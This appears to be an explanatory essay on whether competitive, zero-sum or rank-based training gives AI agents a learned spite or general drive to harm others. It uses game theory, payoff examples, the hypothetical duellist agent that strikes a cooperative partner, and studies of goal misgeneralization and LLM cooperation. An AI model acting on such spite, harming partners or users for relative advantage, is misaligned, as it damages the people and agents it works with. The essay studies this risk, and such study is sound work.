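# Does zero-sum and ranking-based training teach AI systems a general drive to harm opponents?

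## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train some AI systems by making them compete. Programs for Go, chess, poker and several video games learned to beat human experts by playing huge numbers of matches, mostly against copies of themselves, and researchers have since tried the method on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. In most of these contests one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a system trained this way gets a lot of practice at making things go badly for an opponent. It may develop a general tendency to harm opponents, or it may only learn how to win the contests it trained on.

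In an invented example, designers train an agent to fight duels, giving it a point for each win and taking one away for each loss. Over millions of rounds, it becomes good at cornering and stunning its opponents. The designers then send it to clear a warehouse with a second agent, and each agent earns a point for every crate it carries to the door. There are enough crates for both, and the aisles are wide enough that neither gets in the other's way. Striking its partner would make the partner deliver a few crates fewer and earn the first agent nothing, but it strikes anyway.

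One answer is that training left the agent with a *general harm drive*, a learned tendency to lower other agents' payoffs even where doing so brings no advantage, and that it acts on this drive in the warehouse too. The competing answer is that duels teach a *context-bound strategy*, harmful play that appears only where the cues and rewards of the training contest are present. An agent that learned such a strategy should carry crates in any room with the cues and rewards of a warehouse.

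The blow alone is not enough to decide between them, because two more ordinary explanations also fit. The agent may be selfish, and attacking may have earned it more than the designers realised. Perhaps the partner kept blocking the door, and the agent delivered more crates with the partner out of the way. Or the agent may not have noticed that the game had changed. The walls are the same grey, a second figure stands where opponents used to stand, and the agent has learned to attack when it sees this. In that case the attack is a context-bound strategy triggered by misleading cues, and clearer cues should stop it.

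### Training by contest

The duellist learned by *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. The score is called the *reward*, and here it is the point for a win. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule by which it chooses its actions, such as striking left when the opponent is on the left and off balance. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Rewards usually stop when training ends, and the policy is then deployed without them. The question here is what the policy does once the scoring has changed or ended.

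*Self-play* is training in which an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and video games. *League training* extends self-play to a maintained population of opponents, some of which train specifically to find weaknesses in the others. The usual example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

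In a *zero-sum game* such as chess, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the sum must be zero for every combination of strategies, and a game where it is nonzero for even one combination is a *general-sum game*, in which players can gain or lose together. Teams can play zero-sum games too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives football as an example, with one side's shared reward the negative of the other's.

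Murphy's example of a general-sum game is Chicken, in which two drivers drive straight at each other and can each stay on course or swerve. If both swerve, each gets 6. If one stays and the other swerves, the one who stayed gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both stay, they crash and each gets 0. The total can therefore be 12, 9 or 0. The warehouse is also general-sum.

Some training falls between the duel and the warehouse. A *ranking-based reward* depends on an agent's place among competitors, not on its own score alone. For example, a racing program might earn points for finishing ahead of others but none for a fast lap.

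*Transfer* occurs when something learned in training carries over to tasks or partners not met in training. In *SPIRAL* (2025), language models trained by self-play on a single zero-sum game also did well at unfamiliar games that call for similar abilities. This result shows that skills can transfer, but not whether an attitude toward opponents transfers with them.

### What counts as harm

"Harm" can mean three things in this subject, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

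Harm can mean a lower training reward for the opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the system, and the learning algorithm uses the copy's reward of −1 to improve the next version, so nobody is worse off in any ordinary sense.

Harm can mean damage inside the game, such as captured pieces or lost health. An opponent who takes more damage usually gets a lower reward, but a chess player who gives up a queen to force mate takes more damage and still wins.

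Harm can also mean a loss to someone with interests, such as a customer whose savings an automated negotiator drains. The word "welfare" is ambiguous too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it for how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, and say they do not mean wellbeing.

Most of the worry concerns losses to someone with interests, while nearly all the training involves only rewards and in-game damage. An agent trained in duels with health bars may learn nothing more abstract than "empty the health bar". It could be harmful in every other game with health bars but harmless in a price negotiation, because it would not recognise a loss to the other party. A general harm drive in the full sense requires the agent to recognise what counts as a loss for a new partner in a new setting. That is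 fairly sophisticated, and less capable systems may be unable to learn it.

### Being able to harm and being inclined to

The duellist can stun people, but a chess engine put in charge of a warehouse robot could not, whatever it had learned to value. Nobody disputes that contests teach agents to be effective against opponents, but people disagree about whether contests also make agents inclined to harm them.

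Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such inclinations *propensities* and propose a way to measure them. More of a capability never makes a system less likely to succeed. For a propensity, they give each task a lower and an upper limit, and a system tends to succeed only if its level lies between the two. The readiness to strike that wins duels is far above the warehouse's upper limit. An agent with a general drive to harm opponents would keep that high level in the warehouse, whereas a context-bound fighter's level would drop.

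Their test items are also deliberately easy, so that a wrong answer reflects a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Tests for harm need the same precaution, because if hurting the partner is difficult, an agent that doesn't do it may only lack the skill.

Language models with similar abilities can have very different inclinations. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 standard games. The models differed little in coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores on capability benchmarks did not predict which models would cooperate. Low cooperation is not evidence of a drive to harm, since a selfish player also declines to cooperate. Affonso found that the newest Google models cooperated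 until punishment became impossible and then all defected, as a selfish player would.

Almost no tools exist for measuring a drive to harm opponents. In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released scales for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but spite is not among them. The scales do cover cooperativeness, altruism and competitiveness, which is defined as a preference for relative advantage. The team treats competitiveness and cooperativeness as separate traits because a good team player can be high on both.

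The easiest explanation to overlook is that an agent fails to notice that the game has changed, which is neither inability nor inclination in the ordinary sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates a policy that acts incompetently outside its training conditions from one that competently pursues an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had studied the competent kind in game-playing agents. One agent had learned to open boxes with keys, and in the test levels it kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything. Collecting keys had always gone together with reward in training, and the agent had learned to pursue the keys instead of the reward. An agent trained in a competitive game could likewise learn to pursue stunning opponents, and keep doing it when it no longer brings reward.

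*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. In the warehouse example, the blow points to a harm drive only if the duellist could have carried crates and could tell that its partner was no longer an opponent. This condition may be hard to apply to a simple agent. If the agent's policy is little more than a fixed table matching what it sees to actions, "it attacks because it values the partner's loss" and "it attacks because it cannot tell the rooms apart" may describe the same table. The distinction means more for systems that can take in a description of the rules and act on it.

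Even those systems often fail to adjust when the rules change. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. When the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time, whatever the payoffs. When the actions were labelled "Circle" and "Square", all four models played a noisy mix of the two. The original labels had made the models more cooperative. Words like "opponent" and "match" could presumably make a model trained on contests less cooperative, and an experimenter who did not vary the wording would mistake the result for a drive to harm opponents.

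### Spite and the price of conflict

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), by Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, is the main attempt to define a learned desire to harm others. The Center is a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, among other things. The paper defines a spiteful agent as one that is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences", even if only under certain conditions. The word "intrinsically" excludes agents that harm others only as a means to another goal, such as a duellist who stuns a partner to clear the door. Because the motivation can be conditional, the definition covers vengefulness towards those who have done wrong and hostility towards a particular group, as well as generalised spite towards anyone. Macé and colleagues note that vengefulness is found everywhere among humans, while a general preference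 for doing others serious harm is rare.

Spite, on this definition, is not quite the same as a general drive to harm. An agent could be spiteful only in competition, valuing its opponent's pain as an end in itself there but nowhere else. Another agent could attack every partner it met out of habit, without any motive to harm them. The worrying case is an agent that pursues others' losses as an end in itself across many settings.

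A *social weight*, written *w*, makes this easier to handle. It is how much an agent values another's payoff relative to its own, so that the agent acts to maximise

own payoff + *w* × other's payoff.

An agent is selfish if *w* is zero, altruistic if *w* is positive and spiteful if *w* is negative. At *w* = −1, the agent cares only about its lead over others, so if it keeps that preference outside competition, it is willing to lower their payoffs.

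The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned about spite because a spiteful agent loses less, by its own values, from destructive conflict. In Chicken, suppose the other driver is certain to stay on course. A selfish driver swerves, since 2 is better than 0. A driver with social weight *w* values swerving at 2 + 7*w*, because the other driver gets 7, and values the crash at 0. Swerving is better only while *w* is above −2/7, or about −0.29, so even a driver who counts each point the other gains as a loss of a third of a point prefers the crash. With *w* at −1, the driver cares only about its lead over the other, so a crash that leaves both with 0 is worth as much to it as both swerving and getting 6 each.

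A spiteful agent also finds winning more attractive, because it values the loser's smaller share. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that spite may not always raise the expected harm from conflict. It thinks training could select for spite in part because others give in to an agent they believe is willing to crash.

The question also matters in practice for two further reasons. First, Hammond and colleagues observe that in most real strategic interactions the parties' aims are neither identical nor wholly opposed, while research on multi-agent learning has until recently concentrated on pure cooperation or pure competition. A system trained at either extreme may therefore be used mostly in mixed settings, where restraint is useful. Second, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects preferences to last longer than most other features of a policy, because agents will generally act to preserve them.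 That prediction concerns systems more capable than any yet tested for spite, and the Center itself says that good tests are still lacking.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Incentive analysis uses a game's payoffs to work out when lowering an opponent's score is the best move. It can come close to proving whether a training scheme rewards harm, but it cannot show what the resulting policy will do in a game with different payoffs. Predicting that requires an account of how learning generalises, and the existing arguments about generalisation rest on competing views of what reward does to a learner. These arguments can make a general drive to harm opponents more or less plausible, and they help in deciding what to measure.

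Game-playing agents trained in contests often provide a lot of behaviour to study, but researchers mostly observe them in the game they trained on. In that game, an agent with a general drive to harm opponents, an agent that fights only in that context and a selfish agent all attack. Researchers can begin to tell them apart only when the partner or the payoffs change.

Language models are easier to test in new games, since each game requires only a new description. But they have already been trained on a great deal of human writing about rivalry and revenge, so a spiteful move after competitive training may not come from that training. Studies should at least compare the model with the same model before competitive training.

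Researchers can record how people treat others after a contest, but few have tried this with machines. Evolution has shaped human temperament, and Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that competition selected for vengefulness and aggression. A match could therefore change a person's later conduct by triggering an evolved disposition that a freshly trained network would not have.

A direct experiment would train otherwise matched agents with and without competitive reward, then give them a chance to do harm for no gain. Hammond and colleagues ask the related questions of whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any difference survives further training. In early 2025, they listed both among questions that were "largely unanswered".

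## Two-player zero-sum games: when winning and hurting are the same thing

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent's social weight makes almost no difference to how it plays. Call the agent's own payoff *u1* and its opponent's *u2*, and the weighted sum from the previous section becomes

*U* = *u1* + *w* × *u2*.

Because the payoffs add up to zero, *u2* is −*u1*, and substituting gives

*U* = *u1* − *w* × *u1* = (1 − *w*) × *u1*.

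When *w* is below 1, the factor 1 − *w* is positive, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change which is largest. In the duel, a selfish agent values a win at 1 and a loss at −1. An agent with *w* = −1 values them at 2 and −2, and an agent with *w* = 0.5 values them at 0.5 and −0.5. All three prefer winning to losing. They also rank gambles the same way, so each prefers a plan that wins 60 per cent of the time to one that wins 55 per cent. An agent with *w* = 1 is indifferent to who wins, and an agent with *w* above 1 tries to lose.

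Even an agent that cared only about its opponent's loss, and not about its own payoff, would maximise −*u2*, which is *u1* again. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists zero-sum games among the possible sources of generalised spite because, in such games, minimising others' reward is a direct proxy for doing well.

Agents that rank all outcomes in the same order and play equally well collect the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't favor one of these agents over another, and a developer can't tell from the reward records which one training produced. Which weight a learner would acquire depends on how learning works, and the payoffs don't determine that.

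This equivalence holds only if the payoffs are exactly opposite. Suppose the designers also penalise each agent for the energy it uses. A win is worth 2 points more than a loss to a selfish agent and 4 points more to an agent with *w* = −1, but both lose the same amount for each unit of their own energy. The spiteful agent will use up to twice as much energy to win, and it will earn less reward as a result. A small penalty like this can make training favour the selfish agent, at least slightly.

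### A choice that separates the agents

Outside the contest, agents with different weights can make different choices. Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which gives 3 points to it and 3 to another agent, and option B, which gives 2 points to it and none to the other. The agent values A at 3 + 3*w* and B at 2, so it prefers A when *w* is above −1/3. A selfish agent (*w* = 0) takes A, and so does a mildly spiteful one with *w* = −0.2. An agent with *w* = −1 values A at 0, so it takes B.

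With Option B, the agent loses 1 point and the other agent loses 3. An agent gives up *c* points to make someone else lose *h* points if its social weight is below −*c*/*h*. The driver in Chicken faced the same kind of trade-off, giving up 2 points to take away 7, so the threshold there was −2/7. This trade-off never arises in a zero-sum game, because every point the opponent loses is a point the agent gains. An agent could play millions of rounds without ever having to choose whether to give up points to hurt someone.

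When harming an opponent doesn't change a selfish agent's own reward, the agent is indifferent and may harm the opponent by accident. A single harmful act of this kind is therefore weaker evidence of spite than one that slightly lowers the agent's reward.

Watching agents play may not reveal what they want either. In *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) asked what an observer can infer from choices without seeing payoffs. They assume that each observed pair of choices is stable, meaning that either player would do strictly worse by changing its move alone. If the observer sees one consistent choice for each set of options, and any two sets are either nested or do not overlap, then some zero-sum game explains the data, even if the actual game had room for mutual gain. An observer could easily infer hostility from that. Other data rule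 out a zero-sum game. For example, if two drivers both keep left on one occasion and both keep right on another, with the same options each time, no zero-sum game fits, because each arrangement has to be better for both drivers than a mismatch.

### Zero-sum up to a change of scale

The payoffs in a contest do not have to add up to zero for all this to hold. If a chess tournament gives 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and 0 for a loss, the two players' points add up to 1 in every game. Subtracting half a point from each player makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's reasons for choosing a move. *Zero sum is a misnomer* suggests plotting each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. Whatever the scales, the outcomes of such a game fall on a downward-sloping straight line.

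Game theorists call these games *strictly competitive*. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou define them as games in which, whenever both players change their strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. These strategies may involve choosing moves at random. Textbooks had disagreed about whether this class is broader than the zero-sum games, and Adler and colleagues proved that it is not, apart from a change of scale. One player's payoff is always the negative of the other's, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

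In outline, one of their two proofs stretches and shifts each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then flips the second player's, so that both scales measure how well things go for the first player. Because the game is strictly competitive, the two scales have the same best and worst outcomes. Suppose they differ on some other outcome, and call the one where they differ most X. By mixing the moves that lead to a best outcome with those that lead to a worst one, the players can produce a gamble worth exactly as much to the first player as X. The second player must then be indifferent too, so the average difference over the gamble must equal the difference at X. But the gamble sometimes produces the best outcome, where the scales match, so the average must be smaller. The scales therefore match everywhere.

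The condition about random strategies matters because an agent's social weight can affect its choices even when the players rank the results in opposite orders. Suppose the first player gets 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, while the second gets 0, 9 and 10 for those same results. The rankings are opposite, but the game is not strictly competitive. A selfish first player is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. The second player expects 9 from the draw and 5 from the gamble, so a spiteful first player strictly prefers the gamble.

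In a strictly competitive game, write *u2* = −*k* × *u1* + *m*, where *k* is positive. The agent's value becomes

*U* = (1 − *k* × *w*) × *u1* + *w* × *m*,

and the last term is a constant that no move can affect. Selfish and spiteful agents still play identically whatever *k* is. An altruist might not. If the opponent has four times as much at stake, *k* is 4, and an agent with *w* = 0.3 has a factor of −0.2 and tries to lose. A contest with lopsided stakes can thus expose a kind agent but never a spiteful one.

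Checking whether a game is strictly competitive is easy if the payoffs fit in a table. *General Matching Games* (2025) notes that converting the game to a zero-sum one requires only each player's largest and smallest payoff, so the work grows in proportion to the number of cells.

A training game can have the strategic structure of a zero-sum game and still lead selfish and spiteful agents to act differently. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes a broader class of games, in which a player's payoff can also include any amount that depends only on what the other players do. These additions don't change the game's *equilibria*, the sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins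 match and loses one if they don't. Suppose the second player also gets an extra point whenever the first shows heads. The second player can't influence this bonus, so it doesn't affect a selfish player's choices, and an even mix of heads and tails remains the equilibrium. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, a selfish first player does equally well with either side, but a spiteful one with *w* = −1 always shows tails to deny the bonus.

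### Comparing totals

Designers can also create a zero-sum game unintentionally by rewarding an agent for its lead over the other player. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study the *relative payoff game*, in which each player receives its own payoff minus its opponent's. If the original game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same options and payoffs, the relative version is a symmetric zero-sum game.

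Here is what the change does to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Moves | Points | Total points | Reward for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 and 0 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 and −5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now worth the same, although the players get 6 points between them from the first and 2 from the second. The incentive to defect is also larger. In the original game, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. When the reward is the player's lead over the opponent, defecting gains 5 either way.

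Duersch and colleagues point out that different games can share one relative payoff game. For example, if the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 each to 300 each, a selfish player facing a cooperator would now cooperate too, since 300 is better than 5. But each player's lead in each outcome stays the same, so an agent that maximises its lead still defects and gives up 295 points.

Rewarding the lead in a game with room for mutual gain favours a particular social weight, unlike the duel, where agents with any weight below 1 earn the same reward. Option A earns a lead of 0 and option B a lead of 2, so an agent that takes A because it wants the most points for itself earns less reward than one that takes B. The reward is *u1* − *u2*, which is what an agent with *w* = −1 maximises. Over many choices with different trade-offs between the two players' points, only agents that behave as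 if *w* were −1 collect all the available reward. Such an agent may still be selfish in the sense that it values the reward itself and treats points as a means to it.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to inflict a payoff of −100 on an opponent, without losing any points themselves and without the opponent noticing. Players who care only about their own points have no reason to do it, but players who care about their rank always do, and they would even give up a little of their own payoff for it. He notes that with only two participants, the interaction is fully zero-sum. If the reward is the difference in scores, it is worth giving up anything up to 100 points to inflict the loss. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive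 matters little in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments people have mostly run, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent while giving up little of one's own payoff.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with a winner

Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024), in *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, trained a reinforcement learner on 200-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma against fixed opponents. At the end of each match, the learner received 1 if it had more points than its opponent, 0 for a tie and −1 if it had fewer. The five possible opponents included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

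With the payoffs in the table above, a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat in all 200 rounds ties at 600 points each and gets a reward of 0. If it cooperates for 199 rounds and defects in the last, it wins 602 to 597. If it defects in every round, it gets 5 points in the first and 1 in each of the others, and wins 204 to 199. Both wins earn a reward of 1, even though the second leaves the player with about a third of the points. Tit-for-tat repays every defection except one in the last round, so a player always wins by defecting in that round, and only by doing so, whatever it did in the previous 199.

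Diaz and colleagues report that always defecting is the equilibrium among their strategies. They trained learners on different combinations of opponents, in different orders, and estimated how much each opponent contributed to the final result. Training only against tit-for-tat was enough for a learner to do well against all five opponents, including the one that always defects. This surprised them, because researchers who train agents against populations often have them practise against the equilibrium strategy. They suggest that the constant defector may be harder to learn from, or that choosing training opponents for how well they work in combination could be better in some cases.

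A simpler reason may be that a player that always defects never falls behind, because it scores either 5 points to 0 or 1 point to 1 in every round. A learner that picks up constant defection from tit-for-tat would therefore never lose to anyone. It would tie with the constant defector, whereas cooperating once would put it 5 points behind with no way to catch up.

Diaz and colleagues scored the learner only on whether it won, so ruining the joint outcome did not reduce its reward. The experiment therefore cannot show what the learner would do if its own points counted again.

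### Winning by a little

The same indifference to points can also limit the harm, because a reward for winning gives an agent no reason to do more damage than winning requires. Suppose one plan has a 99 per cent chance of winning by one point, and another has a 90 per cent chance of winning by twenty. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first plan has an expected reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If the reward were the margin instead, and any loss were by one point, the expected rewards would be 0.98 and 17.9. Both rewards make the game zero-sum, but only the margin reward gives the agent a reason to keep capturing the opponent's stones once the win is secure.

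AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from wins and losses. Once ahead, programs of this kind often choose moves that give up points, and they win by small margins. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf describes how AlphaGo played when its chance of winning dropped in the fourth game of its match against the professional Lee Sedol. It began making threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or spoiled later opportunities. Kierulf attributes this to AlphaGo maximising its chance of winning rather than its margin. Losing by more makes no difference to a player who is losing anyway, so a bad threat is worth trying if there is any chance that the opponent will miss it.

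An agent trying to take as many of its opponent's points as possible would choose the twenty-point plan and lose nine more games in every hundred. Training on wins and losses discourages that behavior, but it doesn't discourage an agent from doing as much damage as it needs to win, which could be a lot in a duel.

KataGo, a later Go program, combines the two. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that earlier programs learned from one noisy win-or-loss result per game, so when a network lost because it misjudged one corner, the result gave it little indication of what had gone wrong. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, which sped up learning noticeably. Training a network to predict the margin is different from rewarding it for a large one, though KataGo also gives the score some weight when it chooses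 moves. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes an experiment that trained a Go network to maximise its score directly but judged each new version by whether it won. The training therefore rewarded extra points that the evaluation ignored.

The prediction terms also matter because a network that learns to predict who will own each point learns in detail what its opponent could lose. A network trained only on results might never learn this. Knowing what would harm the opponent doesn't give the network any inclination to cause that harm.

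### Playing safe

Strong play in a zero-sum game need not mean harming the opponent as much as possible. A *minimax* strategy makes the agent's worst case as good as it can be. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the classic theorem that, in effect, players in an equilibrium of a strictly competitive game each use a minimax strategy. Self-play in two-player zero-sum games is often used to find such an equilibrium.

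In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. It breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. To exploit that opponent, an agent has to leave the safe strategy, and an agent that always plays paper loses to scissors. The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma works similarly when the player with the higher total score wins. Suppose an opponent defects until its partner cooperates once, then cooperates for the rest of the match. A constant defector ties with it. A player that cooperates in the first round falls 5 points behind, then gains 5 in each remaining round by defecting and wins easily, but the same opening loses to a constant defector.

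Failing to exploit a weak opponent is therefore not evidence of goodwill. Selfish and spiteful agents both want to beat the player who always plays rock, and whether they try depends on what they believe about the opponent and how much risk they accept.

A learner could also learn minimax play as either making its own worst case as good as possible or making its opponent's best case as bad as possible. In two-player zero-sum games, both goals lead to the same strategies. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, shows that with more players even the link between equilibrium and safe play can fail. With two players, the goals can lead to different strategies once the payoffs no longer add up to zero. Given options A and B from earlier, an agent that learned to protect its own worst case takes A, because 3 is more than 2. An agent that learned to hold down the other's best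 case takes B, which leaves the other with nothing.

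## Ranking and placement rewards with three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains. With three or more players, a game can be zero-sum even if no player gains from another's loss, because any game becomes zero-sum if someone adds a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is minus the total of everyone else's. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) traces this trick to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 book on game theory. If the two warehouse agents deliver 7 and 5 crates, adding a third player with a payoff of −12 makes the game zero-sum but gives neither agent a new reason to strike the other.

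Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, uses the same trick to turn two-player games in which both players can lose into three-player ranking contests. Two of the three contestants can therefore share an interest, since both do better if the third comes last.

Brandt and colleagues define a *ranking game* as one that ends in an ordering of the players, each of whom prefers higher places and doesn't care which places the others take. With more than two players, the payoffs need not add up to a fixed total. Suppose two players care only about winning and a third cares only about not coming last, and each gets 1 if satisfied and 0 if not. The total is 1 if the third player comes last and 2 if the third player comes second.

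What matters for harm is whether an agent's reward falls when a rival does well, and by how much.

### Rewarding the lead over the average

The relative payoff game from the previous section extends to *n* players if each agent's reward is its lead over the average rival:

reward = own score − (sum of rivals' scores) / (*n* − 1).

These rewards always add up to zero, because each player's score is added to their own reward, and 1/(*n* − 1) of it is subtracted from the reward of each of the *n* − 1 other players.

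Now let an agent give up *c* points to make one rival lose *d*. Its own score falls by *c* and the rivals' average falls by *d*/(*n* − 1), so the attack pays when

*c* < *d*/(*n* − 1).

With 2 players, the agent should give up as many as *d* of its own points to make its opponent lose *d* points. With 4 players the limit is *d*/3, and with 100 it is *d*/99. If the attack makes the victim lose 100 points, the limits are 100, about 33 and about 1. All three contests are exactly zero-sum, but the incentive to attack is 99 times stronger with 2 players than with 100.

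The limit shrinks because the attacker shares the benefit. The victim's reward falls by *d*, and every other player's reward rises by *d*/(*n* − 1). In a field of 100, only the attacker gives up anything to make the attack, but 98 other players gain as much from the victim's loss as it does. Its reward acts like a social weight of −1/99 on each rival, which is close to selfishness.

If an agent can instead make every rival lose *d* at once, perhaps by crashing a market they all trade in, the rivals' average falls by the full *d*. The attack then benefits the agent whenever *c* is below *d*, however many players there are. Adding players therefore weakens the incentive for aimed attacks but not for indiscriminate ones.

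Evolutionary theorists knew of this incentive before anyone trained agents this way. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, when everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with another strategy does no better than the rest. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, where hurting one neighbour can't change the average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that in a finite population, a player using a stable strategy acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as raise its own, and does so more strongly in smaller populations. Schaffer called this behaviour "spiteful" to describe what the strategy does, without implying a motive.

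Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, explains the result by saying that players act as if each were maximising its own payoff minus the average of everyone else's, which is the reward above. In one of Ireland's examples, four players in two separate pairs use the same strategy and earn 2 each. One player then switches to a strategy that leaves it with −1 and its partner with −10. The average of the other three is now (−10 + 2 + 2)/3 = −2, so the player is ahead of them and its strategy can spread. The limit derived above gives the same answer, since the player gave up 3 to inflict a loss of 12, and 3 is less than 12/3 = 4.

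Ireland doubts that the surviving pair would copy a player who had gone bankrupt, and proposes a stricter rule in which a strategy spreads only if its user doesn't end up with a loss. That rule prevents the switch in this example. Whether AI training follows a similar rule depends on the developer. A procedure that copies the agents that outscored their group and discards the rest would select for the costly attack, even if each agent were rewarded only for its own points.

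Ireland also distinguishes the rivals a player meets from those who only count towards the average. If *N* players count and each match has *n* of them, the average score of the player's opponents in the match gets a weight of (*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), so harming all of them has its full effect only if they include everyone in the comparison. In four-player matches drawn from a population of 100, that weight is 3/99, so an attack that lowers all three opponents' scores by *d* is worthwhile only if it lowers the attacker's own score by less than *d*/33.

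Ireland's main application is to firms that choose how much to produce. A firm that overproduces lowers both its own profit and its rival's. If two firms compare themselves only with each other, the price falls to the cost of production. If they also compare themselves with firms in many other markets, the price is the same as under ordinary profit-seeking. Overproduction hurts the rival but gives customers cheaper goods, so harm to a competitor isn't always harm overall. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) considers cases without this offsetting benefit. It applies Schaffer's concept to small groups, such as neighbouring countries, and finds that evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to choose violent conflict over peaceful divisions of resources in more cases than ordinary equilibrium play would.

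### Prizes for places

Many contests award prizes by finishing place and ignore margins. For example, four agents, Red, Blue, Green and Yellow, are about to finish a game with 10, 9, 6 and 2 points. The prizes for first through fourth place are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so Blue is due to get 2. Blue can give up half a point to make one rival lose 2 points. If it attacks Red, Red ends with 8 points and Blue with 8.5, so Blue takes first prize. If it attacks Yellow, Blue still comes second.

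Here is what Blue would earn under four different rewards.

| Reward | No attack | Attack on Red | Attack on Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Lead over the rivals' average | 3 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Prizes of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Single prize of 3 for the winner | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When the reward is a player's lead over the average, attacking any opponent raises it a little. With placement prizes, an attack raises the reward a lot, but only if it changes the attacker's placement. Green, for instance, gains nothing by attacking Blue, because Blue would still be ahead by 7 to 5.5.

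Red also has a reason to attack, although it is already winning. If Red expects Blue's attack and strikes Blue first, Red has 9.5 points and Blue has 7. Blue's attack then leaves Red with 7.5 and Blue with 6.5, so Red keeps first place. All four agents get the same prizes as they would with no attacks, but Red and Blue have each lost 2.5 points.

Blue could also have won by scoring more than one extra point of its own. The prizes are the same whether Blue passes Red by raising its own score or by lowering Red's, so a learner will tend to pick whichever is easier. In a contest where agents can't affect each other's scores, an agent can move up only by raising its own.

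The prizes in this example fall by the same amount at each place. *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) shows that a contest with such linear prizes splits into separate two-player contests, one for each pair, in which the winner loses nothing and the other player loses a fixed amount. In the example, everyone in effect starts with 3 and loses 1 to each rival who finishes ahead, so Red loses nothing, Blue loses 1, Green 2 and Yellow 3. The four-player contest is therefore six two-player contests, and an attack is worth making if it reverses the result of at least one of the attacker's own contests without requiring the attacker to give up too much.

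An attack can also change which of two other players finishes ahead. If Blue's attack had reduced Red's score by 5 points instead of 2, Red would have finished with 5 points, behind Green, and Green would have moved up to second place without doing anything.

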